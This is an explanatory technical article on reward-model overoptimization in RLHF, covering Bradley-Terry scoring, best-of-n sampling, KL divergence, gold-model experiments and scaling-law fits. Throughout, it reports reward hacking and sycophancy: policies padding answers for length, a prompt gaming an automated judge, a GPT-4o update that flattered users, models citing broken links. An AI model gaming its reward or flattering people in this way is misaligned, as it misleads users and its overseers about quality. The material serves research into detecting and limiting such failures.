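# Detecting reward-model overoptimization with gold models, ensembles and uncertainty estimates

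## Reward models and what goes wrong when they are optimized

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a question and an answer and returns one number, a prediction of how much people would like the answer. Developers of language models, the systems that generate text in products such as ChatGPT, use reward models because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. They collect these choices, train the reward model on them, and then train the language model to give answers that score higher. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

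A reward model's score is an imperfect estimate of what people want. If developers optimize a language model hard enough for this score, the score keeps rising while the answers stop improving or get worse. Researchers call this reward-model overoptimization. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The language model being optimized is called the policy, the model before optimization is the initial policy, and the reward model that supplies the score is the proxy reward model, or the proxy.

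### From preferences to a score

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure in a form that is still recognizable. To build a model that summarizes Reddit posts, the OpenAI researchers started with one already trained on human-written summaries. They sampled summaries of each post and paid labelers to choose the better one in each pair. Their released dataset holds 64,832 of these comparisons. They trained a reward model on the labelers' choices, then trained the policy against the reward model. Developers can repeat the cycle with new comparisons of the updated policy's outputs.

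Each record of preference data consists of a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating the label as ground truth, because it is a judgment by labelers who work under instructions and time pressure and may reward a confident answer that is wrong. In the summarization project, the researchers agreed with each other on only about 73% of comparisons, and the labelers agreed with the researchers on about 77%. Even an ideal reward model would therefore fail to predict many individual labels.

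To turn choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. The probability is one half when the scores are equal and approaches one as the difference grows. Training makes the recorded labels as probable as possible by minimizing −log P over the labeled pairs. The reward model is usually a language model with an added output layer that returns a single number.

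The rest of this section uses an invented example. Suppose every answer in the preference data is between 50 and 150 words long. Within that range, longer answers tend to include more of the steps a reader needs, so labelers pick the longer answer more often than not, and the reward model learns to give 0.02 points per word. A 150-word answer scores 3.0 and a 100-word answer scores 2.0. That difference of 1.0 gives the longer answer a 73% chance of winning the comparison. Against a 50-word answer, its chance is 88%. The data contain no evidence about 400-word answers, but the reward model still scores one at 8.0, which gives it a better than 99% chance of beating the 150-word answer.

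The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 100 to the score of every answer to one prompt changes no probability. The data therefore determine the scores only up to a constant for each prompt. As the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, the zero level is arbitrary, and a score of 3.0 means nothing by itself. Researchers who want to compare reward models must fix the level themselves. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, added a small term to the training objective that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

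Researchers use Bradley-Terry partly out of habit. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, note that picking the best of several answers requires only ranking them correctly, and that simpler classifiers can do this, sometimes better than Bradley-Terry when the labels are noisy.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal and Xu (2023) studied three RLHF settings and found that the gains in reward came largely from longer answers. When they replaced the reward model with a reward for length alone, they reproduced most of the improvement over the initial policy. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that recent reward models still favor length, with rank correlations between score and length of roughly 0.27 to 0.47 before any correction, although their training was supposed to remove this bias.

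However, a correlation between reward and length does not show that the reward model is wrong. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) acknowledges that people often prefer more detailed answers, which take more words. Length is therefore a partly valid signal, which is why reward models learn it. In the Reddit project, controlling for length lowered the labelers' preference for the trained model's summaries by about 5%, but they still preferred those summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time.

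### Two ways to optimize against the score

Best-of-n sampling is the simpler method. The policy generates n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. The language model isn't retrained, but every reply requires generating n answers. For small n this works well. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* mentions that on WebGPT, a question-answering model with access to a web browser, best-of-64 beat the version trained by reinforcement learning.

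If the initial policy's answer lengths in the length example are normally distributed with a mean of 100 words and a standard deviation of 25, about 95% of answers have between 50 and 150 words. The best of 16 answers is the longest, which typically has about 144 words. The best of 1,000 typically has about 181, and the best of 60,000 a little over 200. The reward model's training data contained no answers of either of these last two lengths.

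Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm, often one called proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. After many rounds the policy writes such answers at the first attempt. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the initial policy, so that the quantity to maximize becomes

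average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ initial policy)

where β sets the strength of the penalty and KL is a measure of distance, defined below. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for it. The penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those on which the reward model trained. Nathan Lambert, who wrote a textbook on RLHF, describes the penalty as the main lever in practice in his lecture slides (Lambert, in *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*).

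However, the penalty does not correct the reward model's errors. Eisenstein and colleagues add that it may not even keep the policy's answers close to those the reward model was trained on, because the answers in the preference data often come from a model other than the initial policy.

### KL divergence

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from that of the initial policy. For a single prompt it is

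KL(π ‖ π₀) = average of log( π(y) / π₀(y) ), over answers y drawn from π

where π is the optimized policy and π₀ the initial one. In words: draw an answer from the optimized policy, work out how many times likelier it is under that policy than under the initial one, take the natural logarithm, and average over many draws. The result is in nats, and one nat corresponds to a factor of about 2.7. OpenAI's account gives a useful special case. If someone keeps sampling until an answer falls in some chosen set, the divergence equals minus the logarithm of the set's original probability. The initial policy in the example writes more than 150 words about 2% of the time, so insisting on such answers costs 3.8 nats.

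For best-of-n sampling there is a formula that needs only n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The KL divergence between best-of-n sampling and ordinary sampling follows from ranking the possible answers by score. Each answer has a percentile u between 0 and 1. An ordinary draw is uniform on that interval, while the best of n draws has density n·u^(n−1). The logarithm of the ratio of these densities is log n + (n − 1) log u. For the best draw, log u averages −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. This is about 1.8 nats for n = 16, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. Going from 16 to 60,000 drafts, nearly four thousand times as many, adds only about 8 nats, so best-of-n moves away from the original distribution slowly as n grows.

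Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that this expression, which many papers treated as exact, is in general only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one scoring higher than the other. Selection can at most return the better output every time, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when the n drafts rarely include duplicates, which is plausible for paragraphs of free text but false for answers to yes-or-no questions.

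The same paper restates the known result that an ideal optimizer under the KL penalty multiplies each answer's initial probability by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's score, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. In the length example, this shifts the whole bell curve toward longer answers. With β = 0.2, the average answer grows from 100 words to about 162, and the KL divergence is 3.1 nats. Halving β to 0.1 raises the average to 225 words and the divergence to 12.5 nats, even if the developer did not intend to make answers longer.

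KL divergence, measured in nats, is a poor basis for comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling. In 2022 OpenAI wrote that on tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before real quality began to fall. But *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. Some changes to a policy increase KL divergence without affecting quality, and a well-aimed change that adds little KL divergence can alter behavior a great deal.

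### What counts as overoptimization

Overoptimization means optimizing a proxy reward past the point where raising it still improves the answers. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) use a strict definition in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, a regime in which raising the proxy reward strictly lowers the true reward. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, turns the idea into a test that compares two successive stages of optimization and checks whether the proxy score went up while an independent assessment of the task went down.

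To apply the test to the example, suppose 150 words are enough for a complete answer and the rest is padding. Real quality, on the same scale as the score, rises by 0.02 per word up to 150 words and falls by 0.02 per word after that.

| Drafts per prompt (n) | KL by the formula (nats) | Typical length of the chosen answer (words) | Proxy score | Real quality at that length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
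| 1 | 0 | 100 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 144 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 181 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 207 | 4.1 | 1.9 |

Up to n = 16, the optimization works as the developer wants. Between n = 16 and n = 1,000, the score rises by 0.7 while quality falls by 0.5, which is overoptimization by Wahi's test. At n = 60,000, the chosen answer has the highest score in the table but is slightly worse than an ordinary first draft.

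Overoptimization is different from overfitting, though people often confuse the two. A reward model overfits when it does well on its training pairs and badly on held-out pairs from the same distribution. The reward model in the example predicts the labels on new pairs of answers between 50 and 150 words about as well as it did in training, so it has not overfit. The problem arises when the policy produces answers unlike any in the data, a change that statisticians call distribution shift. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguishes the two by saying that an overoptimized policy does improve at its objective, but the objective was never quite right. That describes the policy fairly, but the reward model still fails to generalize to a distribution that the held-out data cannot test. Overfitting in the reward model can add to the problem, and Lambert lists it among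 the sources of error.

Reward hacking is broader than overoptimization and covers any exploitation of flaws in a reward, whether or not quality falls. Wahi describes a production system for identifying defects, whose explanations were graded by an automated judge. A revised prompt that used vocabulary the judge scored highly raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system's precision in identifying defects did not change, so this was reward hacking without a decline in quality. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also treats overoptimization as one form of reward hacking, but Eisenstein and colleagues use the two terms interchangeably.

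A proxy can also overestimate quality without doing harm. If it equals real quality plus a constant, every score is too high but every ranking is correct. Gao and colleagues consider a proxy that equals the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting for a high score then partly selects for lucky noise, so the expected true reward rises by only Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise)) for each point of proxy reward. With equal variances, a 2-point gain on the proxy corresponds to an expected gain of 1 point in true reward. Sun and van der Schaar measure overoptimization by the gap between the two scores, so the noisy proxy would count. It does not count under the stricter definition, because the expected true reward never falls. The difference matters to a developer deciding whether to stop, since further optimization still helps when the proxy's only error is independent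 noise.

Curves from deployed systems are rarely this clean. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and angry impulses. The company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Automated tests and trials with a small number of users had gone well, though some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, the episode doesn't show how much the new signal contributed, but it does show that a model can do well on its developer's metrics and soon afterward be judged worse by that developer.

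Developers therefore face three separate problems: measuring the divergence between score and quality, reducing it, and noticing it. Human judgments at every stage of training are expensive, so to measure the divergence, researchers often treat the scores of a second, usually larger reward model, the gold reward model, as the true quality. To reduce it, a developer can optimize less, as with a smaller n or a larger β, or make the reward more cautious about unfamiliar answers. Noticing it is harder, because a developer in the middle of a real training run has no measure of real quality, and the proxy score in the example climbs from 2.0 to 4.1 with no visible change in its trend at 150 words.

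## Gold reward models as a stand-in for human judgment

The most direct way to measure overoptimization is to have people judge a policy's answers at several levels of optimization. Stiennon and colleagues did this in their work on summarizing Reddit posts. They trained a series of policies against an early version of their reward model, varying the strength of the KL penalty, and labelers compared each policy's summaries with the human-written reference summaries.

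Light optimization improved the summaries, according to the labelers. Under heavier optimization, the labelers' preference fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model became anti-correlated with their choices. The furthest policy in the series was 250 nats from the initial one. The project's two final policies, trained against later reward models, had moved only 14 and 18 nats.

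Measuring curves like this with human labelers is expensive. The training comparisons alone took thousands of labeler hours. Estimating how often people prefer a policy's answers, with a standard error of one percentage point, takes 2,500 comparisons when the win rate is near 50%. Ten checkpoints for each of eight reward models would take 200,000 comparisons, about three times as many as the project's whole dataset contains. Gao and colleagues similarly chose not to use people because the effects are small and fitting a curve takes many measurements.

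Reducing label noise costs even more. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority choice of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77% on comparisons that several labelers had seen, but tripled the cost. They also had to check that the labelers' criteria did not drift over the months of the project.

### The synthetic method

Gao and colleagues put a gold model in the labelers' place. Their procedure has four steps.

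1. Choose a gold model and keep it fixed. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project that trained language models to follow instructions.
2. Label pairs of answers. The policy writes two answers to the same prompt, and the answer with the higher gold score counts as preferred. They made 100,000 comparisons this way and held back 10% for validation.
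3. Train the proxy on these labels. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They learned only from the choices, as they would from human labels, and had no access to the gold scores.
4. Optimize the policy against the proxy, by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and score the resulting answers with both models. The gold score plays no part in the optimization.

The result is a pair of curves, and overoptimization begins at the peak of the gold curve.

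Cheap gold scores also make best-of-n sampling much easier to study. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, drew 256 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and scored all of them with both models. Suppose the answers to one prompt are ranked from the lowest proxy score to the highest. If someone draws n of the 256 at random and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the answer with rank i is the one kept with probability

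P(i) = C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(256, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Averaging the gold scores with these weights gives the expected gold reward for every n up to 256, with no further sampling. With people, the same calculation would require a rating for each of the 256,000 answers.

The method has changed little since 2022, apart from the size of the models. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model built on Meta's Llama and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters from Alibaba's Qwen family. They labeled 300,000 pairs and tested each proxy on 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts.

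### Putting the two scores on one scale

The zero point of a reward model's score is arbitrary, so Gao and colleagues subtracted each model's average score on the initial policy's answers. Both curves therefore start at zero. In the length example from the previous section, this means subtracting 2.0 from both columns. At n = 1,000, the proxy score has then risen by 1.6 and real quality by 0.4.

The proxy's scores also need rescaling, because the gold labels record only which answer scored higher. A gold advantage of 0.1 and a gold advantage of 3 produce the same label, although the Bradley-Terry formula gives the better answer a 52% chance of winning in the first case and 95% in the second. A proxy trained on such labels tends to learn score differences that are too large. Gao and colleagues therefore multiplied each proxy's scores by a constant, chosen so that the proxy's predicted probabilities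 matched the gold model's as closely as possible on held-out pairs. They also scaled the gold scores to a variance of one.

The choice of scale affects the size of the gap between proxy and quality, but not the position of the gold peak. If the proxy's scores in the length example were twice as large, the gap at n = 1,000 would grow from 1.2 to 2.8 points, but quality would still decline from n = 16 to n = 1,000.

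Researchers can also make the labels noisy by drawing each one at random with the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula assigns. Gao and colleagues tried this but kept the noiseless labels because the results were cleaner. Aouad and colleagues ran both versions, and 33.6% of their noisy labels differed from the noiseless ones. At that rate, two simulated labelers working independently would agree on 55% to 66% of pairs. The labelers in the Reddit project agreed on 72%, so the simulated labels were, if anything, noisier than those of trained people. However, random errors average out as the number of labels grows, while human errors often don't because many people make the same ones.

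### From gold curves to human judgment

A falling gold curve shows that the proxy and the gold model disagree about which answers are better. To conclude that people would also have liked the answers less, a researcher has to assume that the proxy approximates the gold model about as imperfectly as a real reward model approximates human judgment, that the proxy and the gold model do not make the same mistakes, and that the gold model still scores the optimized answers accurately.

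*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains that a small proxy imitating a powerful gold model simulates a large reward model imitating people, whose preferences it describes as a very large "human" reward model. The simulation assumes that the gold model is too complex for the proxy to copy perfectly. Otherwise, enough labels would let the proxy match the gold model, and the experiment would show little about real reward models, which presumably never match human preferences exactly. The paper also shows why more data doesn't fix an imperfect proxy. With unlimited comparisons of the initial policy's answers, the proxy would learn the best approximation for those answers, which is generally not the best approximation for a later policy's answers.

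Nobody knows whether the gap between a 3-billion-parameter model and a 6-billion-parameter model resembles the gap between a reward model and a person. With 20,000 training pairs, Wang and colleagues' proxies predicted 79% to 87% of gold labels on held-out pairs, while Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models predicted 66% to 71% of human labels on the Reddit data. These accuracies don't settle the question, because the human labels were noisy, whereas the gold labels had no noise and Wang and colleagues had removed near-ties. The two gaps may also differ in kind, since a person can look up a claim or run code, and a larger model that only reads the answer does neither.

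Mistakes that the gold model shares with the proxy are a more serious problem, because they make the proxy look safer than it is. Gao and colleagues list correlation between reward models as a reason why their results might not transfer. All their reward models, gold and proxy, came from OpenAI's GPT-3 series. In the length example, if the gold model also gave 0.02 points per word to answers of any length, its curve would rise with the proxy's, and the experiment would show no overoptimization.

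Eisenstein and colleagues found that such overlap is easy to produce. They selected answers with one reward model and scored them with others. Reward models that shared its pretraining, the initial training on general text, gave the selected answers higher scores than reward models pretrained from a different random seed, although the architecture and preference data were the same. Wang and colleagues found a small similar effect between model families. Compared with a gold model built on Llama, one built on Qwen favored answers from Qwen policies by only about 0.05 standard deviations. This comparison can't detect mistakes common to both families.

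The assumption that the gold model stays valid on optimized answers is the hardest to test, because the gold model is itself a reward model with limited training data. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) measured how reward-model accuracy changes as answers improve. Their final reward model predicted 74% of human choices between answers from models trained without reinforcement learning, 70% between answers selected by best-of-n sampling, and 67% between answers from policies trained with reinforcement learning. Part of this decline is expected, since good answers are harder to tell apart. But the researchers also found outright failures on unfamiliar text. For example, reward models trained only on text from language models scored a fluent human-written answer with wrong figures about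 US presidential electors much higher than a human-written admission of ignorance.

Agreement between evaluators gives some reassurance about gold models. Wang and colleagues' two gold models correlate at 0.925 on the initial policies' answers and choose the same answer in 91.4% of test pairs. Three judges from other model families, two of Google's Gemma models and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, agree with the averaged gold score on about 85% to 87% of pairs. Claude's figure covers only the pairs on which it gave the same verdict in both answer orders. If its undecided pairs count as half right, its agreement falls to about 79%.

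What these figures imply again depends on whether the gold score and the judges make the same mistakes. If the gold score and a judge erred equally often and independently, 86% agreement would mean that each is right about 92% of the time. If they tend to err together, they could be right much less often. Both gold models also come from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series and presumably learned from similar data. The models agree with each other more often than the Reddit labelers did, which could reflect either better judgment or shared biases.

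A gold model that agrees with other judges on individual pairs of answers may still disagree with them about whole policies. In some of their runs, Wang and colleagues used the gold model to audit a fraction of the training answers and penalized the policy for proxy reward that the gold score did not support. Runs without audits and runs with audits targeted at suspicious answers ended with the same average gold reward. However, the Gemma judges preferred the final policy's answers to the initial policy's in 67% of comparisons for the runs without audits and 73% for the runs with targeted audits.

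### Choosing a gold standard

A larger reward model that supplies the labels is one of several possible stand-ins for human judgment, which differ mainly in how much they have in common with the proxy.

| Gold standard | What it may share with the proxy | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Larger reward model that labels the pairs | Pretraining, architecture | Its own errors count as truth |
| Larger reward model trained on the same human labels | Labels, often pretraining | Repeats errors that come from the data |
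| Reward model trained on a held-out half of the labels | Labelers, types of answer, often pretraining | Each model gets half the data |
| Reward model from another family | Sources of preference data | May repeat errors common to all families |
| Prompted language model as judge | Some pretraining text | Sensitive to the order of the answers |
| Exact answer checking | Almost nothing | Works only for questions with known answers |
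| Human raters | The blind spots of the original labelers | Cost and disagreement |

Bai and colleagues introduced a held-out reward model as a cheaper substitute for new human labels. They split their comparisons in two, trained a reward model on each half, optimized policies against one, and scored the policies' answers with the other. They did this for reward models and policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The two models' scores agreed closely early in training and then diverged, with the held-out model giving the lower score. Larger reward models were more robust to optimization.

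The split lets both models learn from real human choices. It detects errors that come from the particular comparisons in one half, but not errors common to both halves. In the length example, both models would learn the same reward for length, so the held-out model would give a 400-word answer the same inflated score. Bai and colleagues called their experiments inconclusive for this reason. Eisenstein and colleagues later added that both reward models had the same pretraining, which probably makes the split understate overoptimization.

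Eisenstein and colleagues compared two gold standards. The first was a reward model trained on the same preference data as their proxies but larger than any of them. The second was PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not been trained on those data. PaLM 2 judged which of two answers was better, and the researchers took the majority of eight sampled verdicts for each order of the answers. The two evaluations mostly ranked the training methods alike, but PaLM 2's verdicts showed more reward hacking after reinforcement learning, with the policies' win rates falling as they moved away from the initial policy. The researchers concluded that an evaluator trained on the same preference data as the proxy can overestimate the policy's performance. This is the clearest evidence that the choice of gold standard can change the result, although it does not prove that PaLM 2 was closer to human opinion.

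Prompted judges also have weaknesses. In 15% and 17% of pairs, the Gemma judges of Wang and colleagues chose the same position regardless of which answer was there. Researchers can cancel much of this position bias by showing the judge each pair in both orders, but that doesn't remove a judge's preference for a certain style.

Factual questions with known answers can be graded without relying on taste. Wang and colleagues put 300 such questions to their policies before and after reinforcement learning, and a judge with access to the correct answers marked the replies. Gold reward on general prompts rose in all four combinations of policy and proxy, but the share of correct answers fell in all four. For the Qwen policy, it fell from 41% to 35% with one proxy and to 21% with the other, in the latter case largely because the policy stopped answering. Gold reward probably missed the decline because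 the general prompts seldom tested factual recall, and a gold curve describes quality only on the prompts used to produce it. Insensitivity to factual errors is a less likely explanation, since the gold models gave lower scores to replies that repeated a user's mistaken suggestion.

### Comparison with human raters

Bai and colleagues also had crowdworkers chat with two versions of a policy at once and choose the better reply at each turn. The researchers converted these choices into scores on the Elo scale used in chess, where a one-point difference in reward corresponds to about 174 Elo points. The policies improved considerably during training, but much less than the reward model had predicted.

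Overoptimization did not cause all of that shortfall. The reward model's predictions came from single replies to existing conversations, while the crowdworkers held whole conversations with the policies. When the researchers scored the crowdworkers' conversations with the reward model, a significant part of the discrepancy disappeared. Adding up score differences may also exaggerate the prediction. If one version beats a second by two points and the second beats a third by two, the first may not beat the third by four. The synthetic method avoids the mismatch between conversations because both models score the same answers.

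The synthetic curves of Gao and colleagues match the human-rated curve from the Reddit project only in shape, as both rise and then fall. Gao and colleagues also saw similar-looking curves on the WebGPT task. The Reddit curve comes from one summarization task and policies with varying KL penalties, whereas Gao and colleagues used general instructions and mostly no penalty. Neither team had people and a gold model rate the same policies. The human data therefore support the claim that quality eventually falls, but not a prediction of how many nats a particular system can move before it does. Aouad and colleagues, writing in 2026, still leave testing their results with human preferences to future work.

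### What raters mark and what people want

Even a gold model that predicted human labels perfectly would reproduce any errors in those labels. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that the synthetic method measures only the mismatch between the proxy and the labels, not the mismatch between the labels and what people want. They mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. The raters approved of what they saw, so a gold model trained on their choices would also have given it a high score.

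Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to check facts. The crowdworkers often preferred replies with web addresses that did not work. A language model that learned to invent addresses could gain proxy reward, gold reward and human approval while becoming less useful.

Closer supervision of raters can narrow the gap between their judgments and those of researchers. After an earlier OpenAI project produced summaries that labelers rated highly and researchers did not, Stiennon and colleagues trained their labelers, answered their questions and monitored agreement throughout. Bai and colleagues relied more on crowdworkers' own intuitions, and their researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. Agreement with researchers is a reasonable target for summaries of Reddit posts, but Stiennon and colleagues warn that researchers'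 labels are probably not an appropriate gold standard for tasks on which people disagree about the right behavior. For those tasks, they say, the groups a model affects should help define good behavior.

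## How gold reward changes as optimization increases

Gao and colleagues used gold scores from every stage of optimization to look for a formula that links gold reward to KL divergence. The policies were GPT-3 models that had already learned to imitate human-written answers. They had 1.2 billion parameters, except in one set of runs that used 6 billion. Under both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, gold reward rose, peaked and then fell while the proxy score kept rising.

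This pattern is an average over many prompts, and single prompts can look quite different. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When choosing from 10 drafts, a proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From 100 drafts it picked a sentence about a tornado, which scored −0.34, and from 30,000 it picked a sentence about a pothole, which scored 0.55. The gold model was also wrong here, because it scored the pothole slightly above the sponge.

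### Two formulas for the gold curve

Gao and colleagues wrote their formulas in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n sampling, the rise in gold reward is

R(d) = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning it is

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is measured in standard deviations of the gold score. The constants α and β come from fitting the formula to data, separately for each optimization method and each proxy. A larger α means faster improvement, and a larger β means the improvement wears off sooner. This β is not the strength of the KL penalty, which researchers often also write as β.

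The square root makes sense because KL divergence grows with the square of a small change. In the length example, making the average answer one standard deviation longer gives a KL divergence of 0.5 nats, and making it two standard deviations longer gives 2 nats, so doubling the shift doubles d.

Aouad and colleagues give a further reason by proving that if gold scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, no policy within K nats of the initial one can gain more than σ√(2K). The proof shows that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t, then minimizes this bound by choosing t = √(2K)/σ. So even with a perfect proxy, gold reward can't grow faster than in proportion to d.

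The reinforcement learning formula breaks this limit very close to the initial policy, because its slope goes to infinity as d approaches zero. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the formula probably doesn't hold there. They tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which has a finite slope at zero, but it extrapolated much worse. They also tried a power of d, which needs a third constant. The best fits had a small exponent, which makes the power behave almost like the logarithm. They chose the logarithm based on fit rather than theory.

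Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data only up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats). When they later ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats), the formula accurately predicted the new gold scores. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the formula to the early part of each curve and compared it with the rest. This is weaker evidence because they had already seen complete curves when they chose the formula.

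### Where the curves peak

A curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope of αd − βd² is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

d = α/2β, with a gain of α²/4β

A caption in Gao and colleagues' paper gives α/2β as the maximum gold score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.

With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, gold reward peaks at d = 2.5, or a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, where it is 1.25 standard deviations above its starting value.

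| Drafts per prompt (n) | KL (nats) | d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 1.6 | 1.25 | 0.94 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 25 | 5.0 | 0 |

A policy that moves half the distance to the peak always gets three quarters of the peak gain. In this example, that takes 12 drafts, while reaching the peak takes 1,400, over a hundred times as many. The decline after the peak is also slow. At 60,000 drafts the policy has lost only 7% of its peak gain, and it would take 200 billion to lose all of it.

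For reinforcement learning, the slope of αd − βd log d is α − β log d − β. Setting it to zero gives

d = exp(α/β − 1), with a gain of β·exp(α/β − 1)

The constants of the two formulas are not comparable, so this example uses invented values of its own. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at d = 4.5, or 20 nats of KL divergence, with a gain of 1.8. Lowering β to 0.3 moves the peak to 106 nats and raises the gain to 3.1. The peak's location depends exponentially on α/β, so a small error in estimating β from the early part of a run can put the predicted peak far from the real one.

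### Proxy size, data and policy size

Larger proxies could be optimized further before the gold reward fell. With the policy size and the amount of data fixed, both best-of-n constants changed smoothly, and roughly logarithmically, with the number of proxy parameters. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every proxy size, while β fell as the proxies grew. Researchers can use these trends to predict the peak gold reward for an untested proxy size, at least within the same model family.

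More preference data also raised gold reward and reduced overoptimization, but the constants followed a less regular pattern. Aouad and colleagues later proposed that peak gold reward grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, Gao and colleagues' proxies of every size learned almost nothing. Guessing gives a loss of log 2, or 0.693, and after 2,000 comparisons the proxies' average loss was still 0.686. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times lowered it only to 0.684, while training on 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. Larger proxies did not pass this threshold much sooner, although Gao and colleagues mention that other results inside OpenAI contradict this.

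*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* hypothesizes that proxy reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs are equally robust to optimization, whether they reached that loss through model size or training data. The paper finds only weak evidence for this.

When Gao and colleagues optimized policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same small proxy, gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also similar. This was surprising because a more capable policy might be expected to exploit the proxy's errors sooner. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimization. A proxy with 3 billion parameters gave similar results. However, two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend, and Gao and colleagues warn that their formulas may fail for models that can deliberately manipulate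 a reward model, which theirs could not.

### The KL penalty and the limits of KL as a yardstick

Most of Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. In the runs where they varied it, gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to that point, much like stopping training early. At the same distance, runs with a penalty had higher proxy scores but no measurably higher gold reward, so the penalty widened the gap between the two. They caution that this result could be sensitive to the training settings.

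Other settings seem to give a different result. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares several ways of restraining Qwen 2.5 policies with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, using win rates judged by GPT-4.1 nano. Reinforcement learning without any restraint usually improved only modestly on the initial policy, and a KL penalty worked better. These win rates already include early stopping, so the penalty should have added little if it were merely a form of early stopping. The paper's own method, which penalizes large gradients during training, did better than the KL penalty in most cases.

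Reinforcement learning moves the policy further from the initial policy, measured by KL divergence, than best-of-n does for the same improvement, partly because it picks up incidental habits. For example, if it teaches a policy to begin every answer with "Sure", which the initial policy did one time in 20, that habit alone adds log 20, or about 3 nats, and may have no effect on quality. A second, independent habit that was equally rare adds another 3. Best-of-n selects only on the score, so it picks up such habits only if they go with a higher score. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the policy that the previous step produced, so incidental changes can accumulate. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, whereas in best-of-n it grows only with the logarithm of n.

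Reinforcement learning and best-of-n look more alike when the proxy score, rather than KL divergence, measures the amount of optimization. Reinforcement learning starts with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores, but its gold score then reaches a higher peak than best-of-n's.

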